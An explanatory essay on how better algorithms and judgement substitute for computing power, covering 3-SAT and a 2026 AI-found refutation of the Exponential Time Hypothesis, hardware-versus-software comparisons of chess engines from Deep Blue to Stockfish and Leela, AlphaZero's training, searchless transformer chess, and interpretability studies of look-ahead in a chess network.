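Better judgement lets the same hardware search deeper. A program with a branching factor of 35 would need about 3 × 10^15 times as much computing power to look ten moves deeper, while one with a factor of 2 would need only about a thousand times as much. The computing power saved by better judgement also grows with depth. Lowering the factor from 6 to 2 divides the work by 3^10, or about 59,000, at ten moves deep, and by about 3.5 billion at twenty. These figures compare search depth rather than playing strength, because a selective program that looks twenty moves ahead can still miss something that a full search to the same depth would find.

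### A logic problem outside games

Similar trees appear in 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition, or clause, joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x1 or not x2 or x3". Setting the variables one at a time gives a tree with 2^n endings, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

Researchers had long known how to shrink this tree. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) describes a 1985 branching method whose work grows as 1.618^n. By August 2026 the best guarantee was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. For 100 variables, these growth rates give about 8 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^11 steps, ignoring smaller factors. Better methods thus saved far more work than any plausible improvement in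 hardware could have.

But all these methods are exponential, meaning each additional variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that this is unavoidable in the worst case, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If they are right, then for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

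A method that takes 2^o(n) steps would refute the hypothesis. The notation means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Faster hardware can't give exhaustive search the same advantage, because a machine K times faster only subtracts log₂ K from the exponent. A millionfold speedup lets exhaustive search handle about 20 more variables. A method that took 2^(10√n) steps, for example, would match exhaustive search at 100 variables on equal machines. If exhaustive search ran on a machine a trillion times faster, the method would still be faster from 171 variables onwards, by a growing margin.

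AI systems at two companies found 2^o(n) methods in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. On 26 October OpenAI announced its own model's refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both results have proofs in Lean, and both algorithms count the satisfying settings as well as deciding whether there are any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

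2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

where the O hides a constant multiplier.

### Changing the problem until it splits

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with an example. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 and no clause contained variables from both, one could count the solutions in each group and multiply the counts. That would take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard problems don't split like this, because their clauses connect all the variables.

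The method therefore builds a family of altered problems that depend on a number T. At T = 0 the problem is the original one, and at certain other values it nearly splits into small groups. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can calculate enough about the polynomial at those other values to work out the count at T = 0.

Dias and Lima illustrate this with three variables and the clauses "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3", which have five solutions. They replace x2 in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) times x2 plus T times x3. At T = 1 that clause contains only x3, so the two clauses share no variables and their solutions can be counted separately. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The curve here is a straight line with a slope of −2, so its value rises from 3 at T = 1 to 5 at T = 0, the correct count.

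In a large problem the groups can't be separated completely, so the algorithm also tries every combination of values for a few summaries, such as how many variables in another group are true. It also needs slopes and higher rates of change, which take a lot of computation. Most of the ingenuity goes into balancing the computation these steps require. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

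Each company's algorithm always gives the right count, so neither is a heuristic. Finding them took judgement, but anyone can now use them without repeating the search. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a simpler, 18-page alternative proof within about a month. They had help from ChatGPT, and they already knew that such an algorithm existed, which was a large hint about where to look.

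### No use in practice

The exponent in the new bound shrinks extremely slowly relative to n. Even if the hidden constant were 1 and n were 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the exponent would be about n/2.6, which the older 1.307^n method already achieves for every n.

The actual constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound just runs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima found that, for problems with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement until the combined number of variables and clauses is more than a billion binary digits long, which makes the problem too large for anyone to write down.

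The theoretical gain is also limited. Brunner and colleagues point out that the result is compatible with a 1990 conjecture that rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP.

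Most programs that solve satisfiability problems in practice use conflict-driven clause learning. Such a program guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences, repeating this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies which guesses were responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Heuristics choose which variable to guess next. This method provably takes exponential time on some families of problems, yet it routinely solves industrial problems with huge numbers of variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat it.

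## Chess programs compared with hardware and software held apart

Old chess programs still run, so anyone can play a program from 2005 against one from 2020 on the same computer and measure how much extra computing power would match fifteen years of better software. Testers have done this both by slowing the new program down and by giving the old one more time.

### Deep Blue

People often remember Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, as a triumph of raw speed. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by one of the machine's designers, describes 30 processors controlling 480 chips that could only play chess. Together they examined about 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position, so Hsu put the machine's power at about 8 trillion operations per second.

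Speed had not been enough the year before. An earlier Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but then he found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed, passing up software changes that could have made the search two to four times faster.

In early tests, a hardware bug and a low clock speed held a single chip to roughly the search speed of the best commercial program on a PC. It still beat two leading commercial programs 10–0, and Hsu concluded that it was probably at least 200 Elo points stronger. Some of its better judgement came from extra hardware, because the two sides were matched only in positions searched per second. At up to 40,000 instructions per position, the slowed chip was doing the work of roughly 6 to 14 billion instructions per second, far more than the PC could manage.

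A cleaner example in the same article is continuing the search through any remaining captures before evaluating a position, which usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four. In an early measurement, a program that did this played as well as one that didn't but searched four moves deeper, counting each side's moves separately. Searching four moves deeper can multiply the work by a thousand, so searching the captures was equivalent to having up to 250 to 500 times as much computing power.

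### Stockfish on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020), a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, used Stockfish 8, a free chess program without a neural network, to test how much of Deep Blue's hardware a better program would have made unnecessary. Hippke imitated slower processors by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could search, and simulated about 10,000 matches against these slowed-down copies and against older programs. Hippke then used old benchmarks to estimate the matching processor speeds, and put the error at perhaps 20 per cent.

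On a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions. At the speed of a 1997 home computer, its rating was still about 3,000. It fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second, a speed that a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 could reach. Stockfish 8 dates from 2016, so these results reflect 19 years of software progress since Deep Blue, not the 23 implied by Hippke's later description of it as the strongest program of 2020.

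Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, was rated 2,415 on a Pentium 90, which was faster than the 486. If the two rating scales match, Stockfish 8 was at least 435 points stronger on equal hardware. Hippke estimated that the better software was equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute, or slightly more than ten years of progress in home computers. The advantage was smaller on even older machines, where no program can do much.

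The ratio measured against Deep Blue itself is about 120,000 (8 trillion operations per second against 68 million), but this overstates the gain from software. Deep Blue's chips worked out every legal move in parallel to produce one. This took no extra time in hardware, but a programmer writing ordinary software would avoid it.

Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reports a more recent test with a much greater slowdown. The tester, EvilNalu, ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a tiny computer with roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 2010. Its opponent was Stockfish 1.0, from 2008, on a desktop processor with 30 times as much thinking time. This simulated a classical game in which the new program examined about 50 positions per second and the old one 1.8 million. The new program scored 36 out of 100. With twice the time, it scored 59.5.

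The break-even point is therefore around 80 positions per second, about 1/22,000 of the old program's rate. But the new program does more work on each position. On EvilNalu's machines it searched only 35 per cent as many positions per second as Stockfish 6, which suggests that the difference in compute is closer to a factor of 8,000.

EvilNalu estimated that Stockfish 17.1 reaches a rating of about 2,900, slightly above the best humans, when it searches 100 positions per second. Deep Blue searched two million times as many. At 50 positions per second, Stockfish usually got good positions through superior judgement but often failed to win them. When it was short of time, it frequently overlooked tactics only two to four moves long. Good evaluation therefore replaced an enormous amount of search, but Stockfish still needed some search.

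### Old programs with more time

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) pointed out in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that slowing down the new program is only half of the comparison needed, because a program written for fast machines may gain more from them than an old one does. He therefore offered a prize of up to $10,000 for two tests. The first would find how little compute a new program needs to match an old one on the old one's hardware. The second would find how much compute an old program needs to match a new one on modern hardware. Only the first isolates software improvements that would have helped on the old hardware too, because the second also includes gains from adapting to bigger computers.

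Hippke (2021) tried the second test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, running Rebel 6 on a modern computer against a recent Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. By the Elo formula, a program 1,100 Elo points behind should still score one or two points in 1,000 games, so the gap was probably more than 1,100, but a total defeat can't show how much more.

A comparison over a shorter period worked better. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Between those years, home processors at similar prices became about eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three. Hippke used only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that slower games would give similar results.

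Two other tests gave the old program a large but fixed advantage. Albert Silver, a writer for the chess software company ChessBase, had overheard two strong players say that the past ten years of progress were all due to faster computers. Ratings on identical hardware already suggested otherwise. The new program Komodo 8 was rated 3,232, while Shredder 9, from about ten years earlier, was rated 2,725. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) matched Komodo on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program, on a fast desktop. Komodo ran about 50 times slower on the phone than on a desktop, but it won four games and drew two.

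Six games is a very small sample. If the programs had been equally strong and drawn a third of their games, Komodo would still have scored at least five points about 4 per cent of the time. ChessBase also sold Komodo. Some readers doubted the factor of 50 because phones were only eight to ten times slower on ordinary benchmarks, but another reader timed chess programs on both kinds of device and found a factor of 41.

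Roman Zhukov ran a much better test in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), a post on a computer chess forum. He matched an April 2020 version of Stockfish against Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, on the same processor. Fruit used about 1,100 times as much time and had 32 times as much memory for storing searched positions. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, which put it 151 Elo points ahead. This version didn't yet use a neural network, so its advantage came from better search and from evaluation rules that people had written and tuned.

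| Programs | Years apart | Elo gap on equal hardware | Compute equivalent | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 8 and Deep Shredder 10 | 8 | about 460 | more than 50 | more than 1.6 times |
| Stockfish (April 2020) and Fruit 2.1 | 15 | well over 151 | more than 1,100 | more than 1.6 times |
| Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 3 | 8 | 379 | 32 | 1.5 times |
| Stockfish 17.1 and Stockfish 1.0 | 17 | more than 490 | roughly 8,000 | 1.7 times |

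The yearly rates are close even though the testers worked very differently. Home processors improved by only about 1.3 times a year between the two Stockfish versions that Hippke compared.

The result is very different at the playing strength of 1995. Christiano estimated from further runs by Hippke that Stockfish 8 could have won that year's computer world championship with about 1/50 of the compute used by the winner, Fritz, which is a software gain of only 1.2 times a year. Cheaper hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of much more than a thousand. Counted in doublings, software therefore accounts for at most about a third of the progress. But Christiano noted that nobody can realistically scale the old program up to modern strength, so software matters far more at that level.

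This happens because the gains from extra compute shrink as compute grows. In the comments on Christiano's request, Hippke reported that doubling a program's compute adds about 300 points when it has very little, around 70 in the middle range, and about 30 after some ten doublings. An old program that already gains little from each doubling needs an enormous amount of hardware to gain a few hundred points.

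### Reading the rating lists

Rating lists cover far more games than these experiments, but it is easy to confuse the effects of hardware and software in them. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984, and its top rating jumped in 2008 by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes the researcher Katja Grace's explanation that the association had introduced a faster computer and a much stronger program, Rybka 3, at the same time. Other lists, which had kept their hardware, also jumped, but by less. The difference was roughly the 120 points that the average program on the Swedish list gained, so that part of the jump probably came from the new computer.

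The CCRL rating list, run by volunteers, adjusts for the speed of its testers' computers, so the gaps between programs' ratings mostly reflect software. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks notes that Spike 1.1, which won an amateur championship in 2006, is rated 2,690, about 950 points below a recent version of Stockfish running on one processor.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a statistical study, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected the ratings and computing power of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in strength. They attributed the remaining 12 per cent to things like better algorithms.

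The 242 points are plausible, since they come to about 73 per doubling, close to what Hippke reported for the middle range. The 88 per cent is much weaker evidence about causes. If hardware and software both improve steadily every year, a line that relates strength to computing power alone will fit almost perfectly, because computing power rises along with software quality. Thompson and colleagues argue that engineers' own experiments show that more computing power improves results. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better software in the same years.

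Self-play can exaggerate progress. When the Stockfish team tests a new version against an old one, the new version often exploits the same few weaknesses repeatedly. The team's tests put Stockfish 13 ahead of Stockfish 3 by 631 points, but on the CCRL list, where both face many opponents, the gap is 379. Hippke found that eight times as much compute gave Stockfish 3 189 more points. This is half of the smaller gap or 30 per cent of the larger one, so Hippke credited software with 50 to 70 per cent of the progress. The lower end seems more likely, because Stockfish 3 caught up after only two more doublings of compute. To close the larger gap, each would have had to add 221 points, whereas the first three added an average of 63.

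Frequent draws between top programs, by contrast, make progress look smaller. Stockfish's developers report that version 17.1 gained at most 20 points on its predecessor, equivalent to a score of 53 per cent, but it won nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost. The compute equivalent avoids much of this problem because the tester looks for the point where the programs score equally.

### Software that depends on hardware

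Some better software would have been useless on older machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a large neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on the slow processors that Hippke simulated. EvilNalu noted that the network in Stockfish 17.1 wouldn't fit into the memory of a 1980s PC.

Christopher Whittington (2025), who has written chess programs since the 8-bit home computers, thinks this accounts for most of the progress. In *The future of computer chess*, he argued that modern programs depend on large tables in memory and on enough speed to learn useful things about a position in the first milliseconds of a search. Earlier programmers couldn't have used these methods, however clever they were. Another participant, syzygy, replied that the Stockfish version that beat Fruit would have run well on a 2005 computer. Syzygy's machine had 2 gigabytes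 of memory that year, and Stockfish needed only 8 megabytes for its table of positions in the match.

Syzygy has the stronger argument for the period since 2005. Memory seems to matter little, since Hippke found that changing the size of Stockfish's table changed its rating by only a few points. Complete endgame databases add about 50 points, but Hippke's comparison of the two Stockfish versions didn't use them. Participants in *The future of computer chess* also pointed to ice4, a program of only 4,096 bytes with a CCRL rating of 3,151, though this is less impressive than it sounds because a tiny program can still use plenty of memory while it runs. Whittington's argument is stronger for the 1980s, when a home computer might have had 64 kilobytes of memory.

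Syzygy conceded that hardware also helped by letting developers play huge numbers of fast games to test each change. If half of all games are draws, a change worth 2 Elo points raises the expected score by only 0.3 percentage points, and it takes about 60,000 games to distinguish that reliably from luck. Much of Stockfish's progress consists of small gains like this. A programmer in 1995 might have had the same ideas but couldn't have found out which ones worked.

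The matches on equal hardware don't count the compute used to develop the programs. Stockfish played better than Fruit with a thousandth of the compute, but its developers had used a great deal of compute to choose its rules. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that came from more computation than the old program's makers could have used, or at least to measure its effect. Nobody who ran these tests excluded or measured the effect of the compute that went into testing. About half of the progress from 2013 to 2021 came from better software, in the sense of better play with the same run-time compute, but an unknown part of that half came from computing power that developers used earlier.

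### Beyond a closed game

One commenter on Christiano's request objected that chess is a poor guide to AI in general. People chose to study it because it has a long, smooth record, which means that no single discovery solved it. Its programs improved through many small, chess-specific tricks, whereas in other fields a single paper has made a previously impossible task easy. Another commenter cited Go, where the program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level with almost no search. According to this commenter, older programs can't reach that level even on large computer clusters.

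Christiano answered that chess is still some evidence. If doubling the research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar in the next one. This seems reasonable as an argument that large gains exist in other tasks. If better software can make up for a thousandfold difference in computing power in a game that people had already studied for fifty years, it would be odd for chess to be the only such task.

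The speed of improvement in chess is harder to carry over to other fields. The rules of chess never change, a program can simulate them perfectly, and every game ends with an undisputed result. A developer with a new idea can run 60,000 fast games and know whether it helped. Someone trying to improve a system's judgement about which medical research to pursue might wait years for one result, and still not know whether it came from good judgement or luck.

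## How neural networks learn to judge chess positions

Until 2020 Stockfish evaluated positions with hand-written rules. A neural network can learn to evaluate positions without anyone writing the rules. Some networks now evaluate positions well enough to play strong chess with no explicit search, but they learned from the results of enormous amounts of search.

### AlphaZero's training loop

In December 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess from nothing but the rules. Its neural network has two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game (the value). Before training, both are practically random. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how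 AlphaZero improves them by playing against itself:

1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program counts how many simulations tried each move, and chooses its move at random in proportion to those counts.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
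4. Training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's counts and its value comes closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The method in step 1 is Monte Carlo tree search. In its usual form, each simulation follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose N is 100 and c is 1. Move A has P = 0.6, 80 tries and an average value of 0.10, which gives 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or 0.17. Move B has P = 0.1, 4 tries and an average value of 0.05, which gives 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. The next simulation tries B, which looks slightly worse but has had little attention.

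In step 4, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here v is the predicted result and z the actual one. For each move, π is the share of simulations that tried it and p is the network's probability for it. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent, but 480 of the 800 simulations end up trying it because it keeps leading to good positions. Its target is then 60 per cent. In similar positions later on, the sacrifice will start near the top of the list, and the same 800 simulations can look further along it. The search improves the network's judgement, and the improved judgement makes the next search more effective.

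Alpha-beta search uses minimax, which passes single scores up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. AlphaZero instead averages the values of all the positions its simulations reached after a move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. But it played its training games on 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. The machine used for the matches had four TPUs and would have needed about 15 months to play as many games.

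### The matches against Stockfish

In the first match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish 8 and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues credited the result to the network, which focused the search on promising lines, much as Shannon had hoped his type B programs would.

Many chess players doubted that the match was fair. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who objected that a fixed minute per move stopped Stockfish from spending extra time at critical moments. He also said that the version of Stockfish used was a year old, and that its one-gigabyte table of searched positions was far too small for the number of processor threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had far more powerful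 hardware.

DeepMind dealt with most of these points in a second match of 1,000 games in early 2018. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish also had a 32-gigabyte table and endgame databases. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's lead was about 100 points in the first match and about 50 in the second. AlphaZero had also changed between the matches, but the smaller lead and the rise in draws from 72 to 84 per cent suggest that Romstad was partly right.

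The objection about hardware is harder to answer. In the second match AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, but it did much more computation on each. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) report in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that one evaluation by a version of AlphaZero's network takes about 1.8 billion operations. At that rate AlphaZero performed roughly 100 trillion operations per second, while the 44 processor cores that ran Stockfish could probably execute a few hundred billion instructions per second. Operations on such different chips are hard to compare, but AlphaZero seems to have used hundreds of times as many.

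AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but with a thirtieth, Stockfish scored more. If the estimate above is even roughly right, Stockfish 8 would have been ahead if both programs had used the same number of operations. AlphaZero judged each position much better, but the match doesn't show that it had higher quality in the sense of achieving more with the same compute. It does show that a program could turn a great deal of cheap parallel computation into good judgement without any human chess knowledge.

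### A small network for many positions

In 2020, Stockfish's developers kept its fast alpha-beta search but replaced the hand-written evaluation in most positions with a very small network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu had designed it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

NNUE is fast because one move changes very little of its input, which records which piece stands on which square. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program takes the sums that the network's large first layer produced for the previous position, subtracts the numbers for a knight on g1 and adds those for a knight on f3. It then computes only a few small layers from scratch. An ordinary processor can do this for millions of positions per second.

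In the developers' tests in August 2020, NNUE made Stockfish about 90 Elo points stronger with the same thinking time, although each evaluation took longer. By Hippke's figures of 30 to 70 points per doubling of compute, this was equivalent to using roughly 2.5 to 8 times as much compute, or less if the matches between versions exaggerated the gain.

Much of NNUE's judgement came from earlier searches. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) explains that the network learned from the evaluations of an older version of Stockfish, which used rules written by humans. Later networks also learned from games played by Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero's methods. Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation completely in 2023.

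### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues, who also worked at DeepMind, tested how well a network could play without searching future moves. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This gave them 15.3 billion evaluations of moves in about 530 million positions. Producing them would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

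They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations. It was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in which each part of the input can draw information from every other part. The network scores every legal move, and the program plays the highest-scoring one. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network can't have solved most of them from memory.

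The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in blitz games (fast games of a few minutes per side) on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Part of the gap may arise because people and programs on Lichess mostly play their own kind, so their ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, which gives the network more chances to make a mistake.

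Ruoss and colleagues describe several kinds of position that it handled badly:

- It sees only the current position and not the earlier moves, so it can't tell when a repeated position is about to make the game a draw.
- When many moves win easily, they all get nearly the same top score. The program may then switch between winning plans without finishing any of them.
- It sometimes overlooks a short tactical reply. Chess masters who studied its games found that a single blunder of this kind explained most of its losses to programs.
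- It does poorly from unusual starting positions. A smaller version, rated 2,054 in ordinary chess, fell to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row.

To reduce the second problem, they let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five looked more than 99 per cent certain to win, so the Lichess ratings reflect a little explicit search.

DeepMind described the program's rating against people as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run well above face-to-face tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where people make fewer mistakes. They prefer the label "master", which seems reasonable given how often the program blundered against opponents that punish tactical errors.

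### Chessformer

Leela's developers have since built much more efficient networks. DeepMind's transformer reads the board as a line of text, in which the squares a1 and h8 are far apart although a bishop can move between them. Chessformer, which Leela now uses, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate part of the input. It also learns which squares are related and adjusts those relationships to the position, for example by giving less weight to connections between distant squares when pawns block the way.

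Monroe and Chalmers tested a first version in 2024. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer one. Both papers set the rating of DeepMind's transformer at 2,299, so their ratings should be roughly comparable.

| Network, without explicit search | How it chooses a move | Elo rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | scores every legal move | 2,299 | 427 billion |
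| Older Leela network | one evaluation | 2,096 | 12.5 billion |
| Chessformer, 2024 | one evaluation | 2,347 | 12.8 billion |
| Chessformer, 2026 | one evaluation | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, 2026 | scores every legal move | 2,466 | 152 billion |

The 2024 version matched or beat DeepMind's transformer with about 1/33 of the computation, and the 2026 version did so with 1/56. A Chessformer with only 6 million parameters also beat AlphaZero's network, used without search, by nearly 500 points with an eighth of the computation.

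Most of the factor of 56 comes from how the networks choose a move. The papers count 20 evaluations for a network that scores every legal move, while Chessformer's policy needs only one. A single evaluation by the first network takes only 2.8 times as much computation as one by Chessformer.

Still, it is hard to choose a good move from a single evaluation. A network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to name Stockfish's best move directly was about 250 Elo points weaker than one trained on the same amount of data to score every move. Leela's networks learn more from each position because they are trained to predict how much of the search went to each move, not just which move was best.

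In a smaller experiment, Monroe and colleagues isolated the effect of handling the board's geometry better by training small networks on the same data and changing only how they represented the relations between squares. The new design matched the simplest one with about 60 per cent of the computation, so it was equivalent to having 1.6 times as much computation. The rest of Chessformer's advantage must come from other choices, including its training data.

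Those data took a lot of computing power to produce. The 2024 version learned from 500 million games of about 200 positions each, which an earlier Leela network had played using 600 search steps per move, or as many as 60 trillion evaluations in total. Monroe and colleagues could reuse old games, so the computing power used for the training run doesn't include this search. Chessformer needs little computing power to judge a position, but its judgement depends on a huge amount of earlier search.

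Some of what the network learned would be hard to get from more search. In one game, Leela reached a losing position but found a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break. Fortresses are especially hard for search because nothing changes however far ahead the program looks. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its position as an easy win, and its evaluation stayed winning for more than 100 moves before the game ended in a draw. Without any search, Chessformer gave the only drawing move a probability of 93 per cent and put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent. Monroe and Chalmers picked this example to show the network's strengths, so it doesn't show how often such positions occur.

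### How the leading engines combine network and search

AlphaZero and DeepMind's transformer can no longer compete with the best chess programs. The two leading programs, Stockfish and Leela, both combine a network with a search. Stockfish uses a small network to evaluate a huge number of positions on ordinary processors. Leela runs Monte Carlo tree search with a large Chessformer network on graphics processors. In tests by Monroe and colleagues, an older Leela network examined about 20,000 positions per second.

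In 2,000 games at a fast time limit, the complete Leela program was 112 Elo points stronger with Chessformer than with the older network. With four times as much thinking time, the gain was still 105 points, so better judgement remained useful when the program could search more. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in similar tests over the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17.

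Monroe and colleagues say that most people consider Stockfish the strongest program, with Leela often a close second. Leela has nevertheless beaten Stockfish in several Top Chess Engine Championship events, including the final of the eleventh knockout cup. The two programs divide their compute very differently but are almost equally strong, which suggests that there is no single best balance between judging each position carefully and judging many of them.

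### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without explicit search may have learned a vast number of patterns, or it may have learned to work through future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using one of Leela's networks without its usual search. The network processes the position through 15 layers in turn. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the numbers for the square where the piece would land.

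They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until White's next turn.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple patterns were unlikely to explain the difference. Then they ran the network on the original position and replaced its numbers for one square with those from the altered position.

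Replacing the numbers for the square of the player's second move, in one of the later layers, had the same average effect as cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13. The most influential of the other squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to 37. This comparison left out the square the researchers had altered and the target square of the first move.

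They also found a connection that often carried information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero lowered the probability of the correct move from 50 per cent to 18 or less. Finally, they trained a simple program to predict the player's second move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92 per cent of the time.

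This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, because changing that information changed its choice of move. But the puzzles were hard tactical positions that the network had solved, so the experiments don't show whether it looks ahead in quiet positions or how much of its rating depends on looking ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and considers more than one line. How it does this varies a lot between positions.

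If the network compares several lines, it is probably doing a limited kind of search, but with only 15 layers it can't calculate for longer when a position is difficult. Explicit search still adds a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the same network scored 2,292 when it played its preferred move without search, and 2,858 with 400 simulations. Even if the network does search internally, its judgement is still real, and finding the right line within a single evaluation is a very efficient use of compute.

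### Correct moves that the network discards

Even if the network finds the right move by looking ahead, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its rating rose from 1,082 after eleven layers to 2,268 after all fifteen. But in thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer chose the right move and the final output was wrong.

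Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on 8,648 such positions and found that the look-ahead still worked. They suspected that the last layers favoured safe moves, which are usually right in ordinary games. When they shifted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change corrected 519 answers but made 129 correct ones wrong, so the preference for safety is sometimes useful.

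Search corrects many of these mistakes. With the search that Leela uses to produce its training data, an average of 93 per cent of the simulations went to the correct move. The network had apparently learned a rule that works well in typical games and applied it in rare positions where it fails.

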